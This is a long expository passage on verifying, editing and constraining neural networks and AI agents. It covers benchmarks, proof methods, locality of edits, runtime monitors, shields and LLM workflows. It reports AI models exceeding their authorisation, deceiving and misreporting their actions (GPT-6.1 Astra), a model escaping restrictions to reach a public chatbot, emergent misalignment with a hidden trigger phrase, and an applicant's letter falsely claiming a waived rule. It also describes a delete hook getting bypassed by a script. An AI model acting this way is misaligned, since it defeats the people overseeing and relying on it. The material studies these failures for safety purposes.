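α,β-CROWN still splits on units, but it starts from better bounds. In the income network, interval arithmetic recorded only that E is at most 3 and F is at least 0. A tool of this kind limits each unit with a sloping line instead:

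E ≤ 3 − 0.75x and F ≥ 0.75 × (2 − x)

Subtracting the second from the first cancels x and leaves a risk of at most 1.5. That is below the refusal threshold of 2, so the proof needs no split. The slope of 0.75 for F is a choice, and α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to look for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Networks | Weights and constants in each | Tasks solved by α,β-CROWN |
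|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | about 1 to 2 million | 36 of 45, all violations |
| Two small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 of 200 |

The aircraft networks, which had kept Reluplex busy for days, now had a limit of 116 seconds per property, and three tools solved all of them. Size turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 tasks allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. Transformers combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do, and the people who set those tasks had removed the easy ones. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but ten of its answers elsewhere were wrong or lacked evidence.)

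Most of the image properties are also modest. A typical one is that a particular photograph keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness scale. Proving this doesn't show that the label was right or that the network can handle a different photograph. Guarantees against larger changes are much harder to prove. One network in the competition, trained specifically to resist changes of up to 8/255, classified 57% of small photographs correctly. Its developer could prove that it would stay correct under such changes for only 35% of the photographs.

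One new benchmark, "monotonic ACAS Xu", seems similar to the income property. Its name suggests that it tests whether an output only rises or only falls as some input increases. Four tools found violations in all 50 tasks. Ladner and colleagues have not yet published a description of the benchmark, so it's unclear whether the violations would matter in flight.

Verifiers can have bugs too. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked evidence, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Rounding also made it harder to decide which tool was right. Earlier rules accepted violations within a small margin of error, so one tool could prove a property while another "violated" it, and both could score. Under the 2026 rules, a violation counts against another tool's proof only if it is exact when the organisers run the network. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce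 proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Most verifiers ignore what a network's parts are for. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether knowing this can shorten a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The nearly 17 million possible inputs are few enough to run in full, and the models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

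The researchers had also worked out the mechanism, much as others do when they trace circuits. An attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest number dominates, and the model then copies it to the output. The more of this explanation a proof used, the less computation it needed:

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
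|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check the model's three internal paths separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | 2^21 | 70.2% |

Checking the paths separately cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step saves much less computation and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points, because the explanation isn't completely accurate. A proof has to use the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out, while circuit tests usually fill in average ones. If ten parts of a network each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1, the errors may mostly cancel out in practice, but the proof must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as a key obstacle, and it gets worse as networks get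 deeper.

These guarantees are also weaker than the ones for the aircraft networks. A bound of 95.3% means the model is right on at least that share of inputs, but it doesn't identify which inputs the model gets wrong.

The method may be more useful as a test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to assess any account of a network's mechanism, because a more faithful account should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. This could help researchers choose between candidate circuits that pass the usual tests. The paper also cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

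### The case for requiring guarantees

Some researchers want guarantees for AI systems far more powerful than any of these. The argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) has roughly five steps:

1. Critical infrastructure and other safety-critical systems already have to meet high safety standards.
2. AI systems may soon be at least as critical, as people use them in such settings or give them more capability and autonomy.
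3. They should therefore meet standards that are at least as strict.
4. Above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence.
5. Research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible while keeping the systems competitive.

Comparing standards for AI with existing standards is reasonable, but AI standards could be just as strict without requiring a proof about every part of a system. MIRI lists flight controls, railway controls and pacemakers among the systems to which engineers have applied formal verification. However, it also quotes Bowen and Hinchey, who wrote in 1995 that engineers rarely apply such methods to a whole system. In one project often cited as a major success, engineers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

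Requiring developers to prove safety would make a practical difference. A regulator who had to prove the aircraft networks dangerous might have learned little from 1.5 million simulations. A developer who had to prove them safe would have needed something like Bak and Tran's analysis, and would have found the collisions. The drawback is that a safe system may be rejected because nobody can prove it safe. In 2017, a developer would have failed to certify four networks on the property about distant intruders because the verifier ran out of time.

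The claim that guarantees are feasible is the most doubtful. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights and constants, and current language models are vastly larger. One reply is that the large network could write a smaller program together with a proof that the program is safe, or a verified component could check the network's actions as it runs. Nobody would then need to prove anything about the large network itself. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the AI could do the hard part. There is some sign that AI can help with this kind of work. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and none of its answers counted as incorrect.

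Proving safety in the world is harder because it requires a mathematical model of the world. Bak and Tran had one because aircraft turn in predictable ways, but they still had to assume that the intruder flies straight. A model can allow for a wide range of behaviour, and the guarantee then holds as long as the world stays within that range. If the range is too wide, however, the guarantee becomes false. Bak and Tran point out that no system can protect an aircraft from a faster intruder that is trying to hit it. The proposal asks for high confidence rather than certainty, so a proven limit on the probability of an accident might be enough, but calculating one would require reliable probabilities for what intruders do.

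A sufficiently accurate model may be possible for aircraft, where there are few inputs and the physics is well understood. Nobody has a model nearly as accurate of how millions of people will respond to an assistant's medical or financial advice. The case for requiring proofs is therefore strongest for narrow controllers, although the proposal is mainly a response to the growing power and autonomy of AI.

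### Defining "pedestrian" and "harm"

Even with a perfect model of the world and a fast verifier, someone has to state what the system must do. For aircraft, "less than 500 feet apart" is a workable substitute for "too close". But a car must avoid pedestrians, and nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Such a definition would have to include a child on a scooter and someone lying in the road, but exclude a picture of a person on a billboard.

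Verification researchers get round this by using examples. In the competition's object-detection benchmark, the network passes if it still finds the same object after small changes to a particular image. Another benchmark is meant to capture the meaning of sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Its designers generate rewordings of a sentence, convert each into a list of 30 numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The network must classify every point in the box the same way. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these tasks and found violations in 662. But a violation may occur at a point that doesn't correspond to any real sentence, and a proof doesn't cover new rewordings that may fall outside the box.

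Hand-written code has the same problem. A programmer can write "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake", and a verifier can prove that the car brakes whenever the variable `pedestrian` is true. The proof doesn't show that the variable is true whenever a person is in the road. MIRI quotes Fox's 1993 warning that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards the system will meet.

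"Harm" is even harder to define. To put the rule "never give a harmful dose" into a hospital's program, someone has to turn it into numbers, such as a limit of 4 grams a day. A verifier could prove that the program never exceeds that limit, but 4 grams may be too much for a patient with liver disease, and refusing a larger dose may occasionally harm someone who needs it.

A doctor reviewing that program can at least find the line that sets the dose limit and ask who chose it. A network trained on past prescriptions has no such line, so someone has to decide on a limit and write it down separately before anyone can prove that the network's doses are safe.

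## Changing one behaviour without changing others

If a doctor wants the hospital's dose limit lowered from 4 grams a day to 3, a programmer changes one number. Even a change this small takes four steps: stating it exactly, making it, confirming that the program now behaves as intended, and confirming that nothing else changed. If another part of the program sets the largest single dose at a quarter of the daily limit, the edit would also lower that maximum from 1 gram to 750 milligrams, which the doctor didn't ask for.

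### Measuring spillover

The target set is the group of inputs whose outputs are supposed to change. A simple measure of locality is the share of all other inputs whose outputs change too:

spillover = inputs outside the target set whose output changes ÷ all inputs outside the target set

Replacing "refer to a loan officer" with "refuse" in the loan tree changes the outcome for the two possible applicants who have a missed payment and a guarantor. The outcome stays the same for the other six, so the spillover is 0 ÷ 6 = 0.

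Suppose the lender meant to refuse only applicants who also want a large loan. The target set shrinks to one applicant, but the same edit still refuses two. The extra refusal makes the spillover 1 ÷ 7, or 14%. The lender could fix this by adding a question below that ending to check the repayment.

The training step for borrower 8 in the two-unit network was much less local. Here are its effects on all eight applicants:

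| Missed payment | Large repayment | Guarantor | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no (borrower 8) | 0.300 | 0.363 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.250 | 0.305 |
| yes | no | no | 0.250 | 0.290 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.150 | 0.182 |
| no | yes | no | 0.250 | 0.273 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| no | no | yes | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 |

Four of the other seven outputs changed, a spillover of 57%. But if the lender refuses anyone whose output is above 0.36, only borrower 8's decision changes, and the spillover measured in decisions is zero. The four outputs have still moved towards the cut-off, and later training steps could push them over it. A tester who looks only at decisions can miss a side effect while it builds up.

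Nobody can test a car or a language model on every input, so testers use a sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs show no unintended change, up to 0.3% of all inputs could still be affected (at 95% confidence). For a system that answers a million questions a day, that would be 3,000 answers a day. The sample also has to resemble the inputs that matter, and a random one will contain few rare emergencies.

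### Tesla's rolling stop

American traffic law requires a complete stop at a stop sign, but many drivers slow to walking pace and roll on. In October 2020 Tesla deliberately added this habit to its FSD software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions, which amount to this rule:

```
If the driver has enabled rolling stops
and the car is approaching an all-way stop
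and it is travelling below 5.6 mph
and it detects no relevant moving cars near the intersection
and it detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
and visibility is sufficient
and every road into the intersection has a limit of 30 mph or less:
    drive through without stopping
Otherwise:
    stop completely
```

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the "rolling stop" function. Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that the fix would arrive as a software download.

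If the code matched the description, this change was very easy to make. Disabling the function has the same effect as making the first condition permanently false. The cars would then do what they already did for any driver who had left the setting off, so Tesla's engineers could observe the new behaviour before imposing it on everyone. They could also list the situations in which the cars would behave differently.

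The behaviour persisted, though. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the FSD beta software, and Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections included "not coming to a complete stop". Tesla had removed a deliberate cause of incomplete stops, but a car might also fail to stop because it detects a sign too late, so it is harder to confirm that cars now stop than to confirm that a function is off.

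### Stop signs in version 12

When Tesla switched to a single driving network, it removed the rule about stop signs along with the rest of its city-driving code. Elon Musk demonstrated an early build of version 12 in a live video in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reported Musk's explanation that the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, because the system had learned from videos of human driving. At one intersection, the car slowed down at the sign, drove over the painted line and carried on.

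Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driving software team, said during the drive that the company's data showed only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. A network that imitates typical drivers will therefore learn to roll through them. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted, though on this drive the training had not fully worked.

Neither man explained how Tesla had changed the training. If Elluswamy's figure is right, about 5,000 of every million clips of stop signs would show full stops. Tesla could have discarded the other 995,000, or kept them and made each full stop count for more in training. To give full stops half of the total influence, each one would have to count 199 times as much as a rolling stop.

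Either method could have side effects. The few people who stop completely may do so because a pedestrian is crossing or a police car is parked nearby. A network trained mostly on their clips might learn to wait for a pedestrian who isn't there. It might also begin to make full stops at yield signs, which could surprise the driver behind when the road is empty. These are guesses, but the engineers would have to test for such effects, whereas they had no reason to check yield signs when they removed the old function.

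The instruction "always stop completely" is equally easy to state for both systems. In the old code, an engineer could write it directly as a condition. To teach it to the network, engineers had to turn it into a set of examples, and the network might learn something else those examples have in common.

### XCON's 6,200 rules

Written logic is often much harder to change than Tesla's rolling stop, which was one well-labelled function. The expert system XCON began as R1, a program that worked out how to assemble VAX computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. A customer's order might leave out a cable or include more disk drives than the other parts could support. The program added whatever was missing and drew diagrams for the technician assembling the machine.

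In *R1*, McDermott (1980) described extracting 480 rules from Digital's experts. Of these, 96 determined when to begin a part of the job and 384 determined how to extend a half-finished design. He concluded that the knowledge in an expert system built this way is "quite easy" to refine and extend.

Seven years later, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

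Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance problem "a nightmare" and attribute much of the trouble with large rule systems to rules whose purpose nobody has clearly specified. A maintainer can read such a rule's conditions and action without knowing what it does in the program as a whole, or what will break if it is removed.

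The way R1 chose between rules also made its behaviour hard to predict. Rules in a tree have fixed places, but R1 repeatedly looked for every rule whose conditions matched the current state of the design, then picked one to run. If two rules matched and one used all the facts that the other used plus some more, R1 preferred the more specific one. Suppose that the lender used this scheme with two rules:

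```
Rule 1: If the applicant has missed a payment, refuse.
Rule 2: If the applicant has missed a payment and has a guarantor,
        refer to a loan officer.
```

Suppose a lender's rule 1 refuses anyone who has missed a payment, and rule 2 covers anyone who has missed a payment and has a guarantor. Both rules match an applicant with a missed payment and a guarantor, and rule 2 wins because it is more specific. A colleague then adds rule 3, which offers a savings account to anyone who has missed a payment and lives locally. Rule 3 overrides rule 1 for local applicants who have missed a payment and have no guarantor, so the lender stops refusing them, although nobody has edited rule 1. If a local applicant has missed a payment and has a guarantor, rules 2 and 3 both match and neither is more specific, so the lender needs another way to choose between them.

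McDermott deliberately relied on this preference for special cases, which lets an engineer add an exception without rewriting the general rule. But the preference causes problems when thousands of rules can override one another. Yen and colleagues wanted to replace such implicit ways of choosing between rules with explicit ones, partly to make the rules more predictable.

So written rules are not always easy to change, and McDermott's optimism did not last as his program grew. But Digital's staff still changed thousands of rules a year, presumably mostly to keep up with new hardware, and the program kept working.

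### Retraining

The most common way to change a network is to retrain it on new data or with a different measure of error. In 2015 Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the problem with this as "changing anything changes everything". A trained model mixes its inputs, so a change to one can alter the best weights for all the others. Changing the selection of training examples or the training settings can have the same effect.

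This happens even in a linear model. Suppose that a lender estimates risk as

risk = 0.6 × missed payment + 0.2 × overdraft

and that half of the borrowers with overdrafts have also missed a payment. The lender then stops collecting payment histories and retrains the model on overdrafts alone. The new weight on overdrafts is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, because an overdraft now also serves as a clue about missed payments. A borrower who has an overdraft but has never missed a payment goes from a risk of 0.2 to 0.5. Deleting one column has made a different column count for more than twice as much.

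Overall accuracy can hide these changes. If retraining raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 91%, the new model may have corrected 1% of the answers and left the rest unchanged, or it may have corrected 8% and broken 7%. Developers can tell which happened only by comparing the two models case by case.

### Editing one fact

Researchers have tried to avoid retraining by changing only the weights that hold a particular fact. In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues published a well-known method called ROME, which can make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treat a matrix in the network as a lookup table. One vector, k, represents the subject (the Eiffel Tower), and multiplying it by the matrix W produces another vector that carries facts about it. To replace that result with a new vector, v, the simplest edit is

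new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (k·k)

where k·k is the sum of the squares of k's entries. When k comes in, the new matrix gives exactly v. For any other vector q, the result shifts by

(v − Wk) × (k·q) ÷ (k·k)

The edit therefore has no effect on q only if k·q is zero, meaning the two vectors are at right angles. If k is (1, 0) and the Louvre's vector is (0.6, 0.8), the Louvre gets 60% of the change intended for the Eiffel Tower. ROME uses a version of this formula that disturbs typical inputs less, but vectors for related subjects usually overlap somewhat.

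An edit should sometimes change related answers too. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, within walking distance of the Colosseum. Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 with a benchmark of about 5,000 edits and found that the editing methods often failed to produce them. A model might name the new city and still give the old country. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

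Both problems arise because it is hard to specify which answers belong in the target set. The lender can list them for the loan tree, but nobody has listed them for a fact about a building, where the set includes everything that follows from the fact and nothing else.

In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that the layers in which a tracing method located facts were a poor guide to the layers in which edits worked best. Even an accurate trace can therefore be of little help to someone who wants to change the behaviour.

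### Steering

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the network's internal activity while it runs. Researchers might record the activity on polite and rude sentences and subtract one average from the other, which gives a vector v. They then add a multiple of v to the activity h at some layer:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly v is added to the network's activity. If a later part of the network measures the activity in direction u, its reading changes by α × (u·v). Suppose v is (1, 0.3), and the network uses the first number for politeness and the second for agreeing with the user. With α = 2, politeness rises by 2 and agreement by 0.6. Raising α to make the network more polite also increases the unwanted agreement.

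In 2024, Anthropic publicly demonstrated a Claude model in which it had strengthened a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in answers to all kinds of unrelated questions, so changing one feature had changed its behaviour widely.

The same year, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic measured the side effects of steering features related to social bias. Moderate steering could shift the intended kind of bias without much loss of general ability, but strong steering made the model worse at ordinary questions. Some features also affected kinds of bias not covered by their labels. For example, a feature associated with gender bias changed the model's answers about age.

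A clear advantage of steering over retraining is that setting α back to zero recovers the original network. While α is nonzero, the vector affects every input unless someone adds a test to decide when to use it.

### Emergent misalignment

An experiment with computer code provides an alarming example of poor locality. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without disclosing it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

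The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About a fifth of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave malicious advice. In some of them, the model proposed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

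Two comparisons were especially useful. Training on secure code did not have the effect, so training on code was not the cause by itself. Training on the same insecure code did not have the effect either when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class, although the model learned to write equally unsafe programs. The difference was apparently in what the examples implied about the assistant, which was deceiving its users in the original examples and helping them in the security class examples.

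The developers of the training data could describe the target set as "requests for code", but a more general tendency to harm the user fits the same examples. Training reinforces whatever reduces the error, regardless of which description the developers had in mind. The stop-sign clips could cause the same kind of mistake.

The researchers chose questions that gave the model room to express such views, so the figure of one fifth doesn't estimate spillover in ordinary use. Most of its answers were still normal. Another of their experiments shows how hard the fourth step of control can be. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned mostly when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have asked thousands of questions and found little wrong.

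Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later got the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports instead of insecure code, even in models far smaller than GPT-4o. The same year, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found features in affected models that became more active after the training, including one they associated with a toxic persona. Steering with that feature could increase or reduce the misalignment. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

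That last result is encouraging because it suggests the damage is fairly easy to repair once noticed. It also fits the idea that training had strengthened one broad tendency rather than thousands of separate bad habits. Barez and colleagues list steering and knowledge editing among the ways that understanding a model's internals could make it safer. Here, that understanding helped researchers identify a likely cause, but ordinary questioning revealed the problem.

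### Instructions and rules

People who use a language model usually change its behaviour by telling it what to do. A lender might write, "Refuse anyone who has missed a payment and has no guarantor." The loan tree could contain the same sentence as a rule, which the computer would execute. A language model calculates its reply from text that includes the sentence, so the instruction makes a refusal more likely but does not guarantee it.

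The applicant's letter is also part of that text, so the model's answer may change if the applicant writes that a manager has already waived the rule. A letter cannot affect the loan tree, because the program reads only the answers to its questions.

Even a model that follows an instruction 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 actions, if failures are independent.

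Instructions still have real advantages. Anyone can write one in a minute and delete it just as quickly, and it need not affect other users. As the tests with edited facts showed, a model may also work out the consequences of a statement in its prompt better than those of a change to its weights. If the lender needs certainty that no such applicant gets a loan, however, it has to enforce the rule in code outside the model. (Such code can have gaps too. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September 2026 through a hole in restrictions meant to keep it offline.)

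### GPT-6.1 Astra

The difference between an instruction and a rule matters most for agents, language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. A user might ask an agent to repair one program and leave the rest of the system alone. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for agent work, partly because it did not reliably respect such limits.

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks in internal tests without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

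OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", where a model stops before it has finished a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to this, but that it sometimes continued without asking the user for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

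OpenAI has not established that training against laziness caused this result, but it could have. A missing password and a restriction in the instructions are both obstacles to finishing the job, and a model that gets credit for persistence may learn to get past either. The public accounts are press reports of the company's own tests, and they give no rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the model exceeded its authority or how much worse it was than the previous version.

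OpenAI discovered the side effect in the tests before the release, but the company had no quick way to remove it and keep the improvement. It plans to investigate what caused the regression while it continues to refine the model. Digital's engineers could have listed the rules that changed between two versions of XCON. Two versions of a trained network, however, may differ in nearly every weight, and a list of those differences would not explain why one of them stopped asking for permission.

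## Combining learned components with written rules

A lender can put its refusal rule in code and leave the rest of the job to a learned model. Engineers have combined written rules with learned components in three ways, which provide different guarantees. They have built written rules around a network, trained a network to respect rules, and had a learned system produce explicit logic that then makes the decisions.

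### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture puts a simple, trusted program behind a complicated one that nobody can verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose that engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't do the same for a much faster one. They run the fast program first, through an interface that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. A short check then confirms that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting. The final answer is correct whatever the fast program contains. (Without the interface, a program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass the check.)

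Steering a vehicle is harder, because there may be no way to check that a command is the right one. Sha instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The system rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and accepts the rest. He cites the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated primary control software and a secondary controller based on the older 747's. The primary software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

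*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to neural networks, which it treats as untrustworthy by definition. The network runs in one isolated part of the computer. A monitor and a simple backup controller run in another, where a cyberattack on the network's software should not reach them. The backup can also take over if the network's answer arrives late. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the backup prevented faults that the network would have caused.

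*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in such a design. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the backup must start braking when an obstacle is 42 metres away. If the monitor waited until the obstacle was 30 metres away, it would detect the danger correctly, but the car would still hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

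For a simple machine such as the pendulum, engineers can calculate in advance a set of states from which the backup can recover. For the rover, Nesti and colleagues instead set limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. If the limits are too cautious, the backup does most of the driving and the network is wasted. The backup in the traditional design also never gives control back once it has taken over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The version in that paper can return control to the network and retrain it while the system is running.

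The backup can be simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll and pull to stop aircraft from flying into the ground. Cars have no manoeuvre that is safe as often, since stopping abruptly in a motorway lane can cause a crash.

It can also be hard to prove that a backup works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) avoids this proof. The backup proposes a sequence of commands meant to bring the machine to safety after the network's next action, and a trusted module checks the sequence before allowing the action. If the check fails, the machine follows the last sequence that passed. The backup can therefore contain errors, but the trusted module still needs an accurate model of how the machine moves.

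### Shielding on a small grid

A shield checks each action before it happens and blocks any that could lead to a violation of a written specification. Suppose a delivery robot has to get from B1 to A4 on this floor:

```
        1        2        3        4
A      dry      dry      dry      goal
B     start     wet      wet     stairs
C      dry      dry      dry      dry
```

The robot can move one square up, down, left or right, but on a wet square it keeps sliding in the same direction until it reaches a dry one. The specification is that it never enters B4, where it would fall down the stairs.

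We can find the unsafe moves by working backwards from the stairs at B4. Moving down from A4 or up from C4 takes the robot straight there. A robot sliding right across B3 or B2 will also end up there. Moving right from B1 is therefore unsafe, even though the next square is only wet. A guard that checked only one square ahead would allow that move and could do nothing once the robot was sliding.

The shield blocks these three moves and allows the other 20 possible moves from the dry squares. At B1, it can limit the network to up or down, or it can let the network output any move and replace "right" with "up". Either way, the robot never reaches the stairs, however badly the network has learned. The shield does not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal, because moving back and forth between A1 and A2 indefinitely also satisfies the specification.

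In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues automated this backward search for networks that learn by trial and error. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Water can flow in at 2 litres a second while none flows out, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can close. The level must stay below 100 litres, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

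The shield provably enforces the specification and blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation. The work needed to build it depends on the specification and a rough model of the environment, not on the size of the network. This is a big advantage over verification methods that have to analyse the network itself.

The proof depends on the rough model. If the robot sometimes drifts one column to the right as it slides, and the model omits this, the shield would allow a move down from A3 that can take the robot into the stairwell. The shield also has to stay on after training. When the shield replaces an unsafe move during training, the trainer can penalise the network for its original choice or give it the reward for the replacement, but neither guarantees that the network will stop proposing unsafe moves.

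### Nvidia's two driving systems

Some cars now run a learned driving system alongside a more traditional one. Nvidia says its DRIVE AV software uses an end-to-end AI system for most of the driving and runs a "classical safety stack" in parallel. Nvidia chose the Mercedes-Benz CLA for the software's US launch as a driver-assistance system, which a person must supervise.

TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) describes the second system as rules-based. It quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". This design is very close to Simplex, and the evaluator has the same difficult job as Sha's monitor. Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence. If it relies on the network's own estimate, it will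 miss cases in which the network is confidently wrong.

The companies want to use the pairing in cars with no human driver. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes an S-Class that runs both systems in parallel and is designed to support future robotaxis. Mercedes and Nvidia extended their partnership on 16 October 2026, with driverless operation under defined conditions as a goal. Infobae's *Nvidia desarrollará autos sin conductor de nivel 4 con Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that they gave no launch date, and Market Business News' *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* reports that the announcement included no independent safety results.

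The CLA earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, and Nvidia credits the car's active safety features with part of that result. But the rating covers the whole car, so it can't show how often the evaluator switches to the simpler system or whether it switches in time.

### What the guard can see

A written rule can act only on what the car detects. Suppose the monitor in the braking example gets its distances from a network that overestimates them by a fifth. When the obstacle is 35 metres away, the monitor reads 42 and starts to brake. The car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, although the monitor and the backup both worked as written.

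Alshiekh and colleagues mention "never jumping the red light" as a requirement that written logic could enforce. The same limit applies here, because a shield cannot enforce the rule when the network misclassifies a red light as green.

A second perception system helps, and Nvidia says its safety-certified system handles both perception and planning. The second system helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are unrelated, both will miss about one obstacle in a million. But if half of the first system's misses happen in fog, and the second system misses half of those obstacles, both will miss about one in 4,000, which is 250 times as often.

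A rule that depends only on distance can avoid much of this problem, because radar and lidar can measure some distances without a trained network. These sensors can't measure whether someone on the pavement is about to step into the road.

Researchers can also allow for errors they have already found. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a practical complement where full verification is out of reach, and proposes using testing to set the monitor's thresholds. If tests showed that the network could overestimate distances by up to a fifth, engineers could set the backup to brake at a reading of 50.4 metres instead of 42. This would restore the original margin for errors of that size, but would not help if the network missed an obstacle altogether.

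### Language models at fixed steps

Software that uses language models can have a similar structure. In December 2024 Anthropic published advice for developers that distinguished workflows from agents. In a workflow, ordinary code determines the order of the steps and calls a model at some of them. In an agent, the model determines what to do next and which tools to use. Anthropic recommended starting with the simplest design that works, and described workflows as more predictable for well-defined tasks.

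Our lender could build a workflow like this:

```
1. Model: read the applicant's documents and fill in the form.
2. Code:  check that every answer is present and within a plausible range.
3. Code:  run the loan tree.
4. Model: draft a letter that gives the decision and the reasons.
5. Code:  check the decision and reasons against the tree's path,
          and send the letter to a clerk if they differ.
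```

Only the tree can approve a loan, but it relies on the form that the model filled in. If the model reads an income of 3,000 as 8,000, the number may be plausible enough to pass step 2, and the tree will then apply its rules correctly to the wrong income. The car has the same weakness, because its model can misread the road.

The designer of a workflow also has to anticipate its steps. That is reasonable for loan applications but not for finding an unknown fault in a large program, so people use agents for such work and put rules around individual actions instead. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in 2025, has "hooks", commands that a user can set to run at fixed points, such as before the agent uses a tool. A hook can block the action, as a shield does, but it usually has no model of what will happen next. A hook that blocks a particular delete command won't necessarily stop the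 agent from writing a short program that deletes the same files.

### Putting rules into training

Some rules are useful guides rather than strict limits, so engineers may want a network to take them into account without always obeying them. The usual method adds a penalty to the measure of error:

total error = prediction error + λ × rule violation

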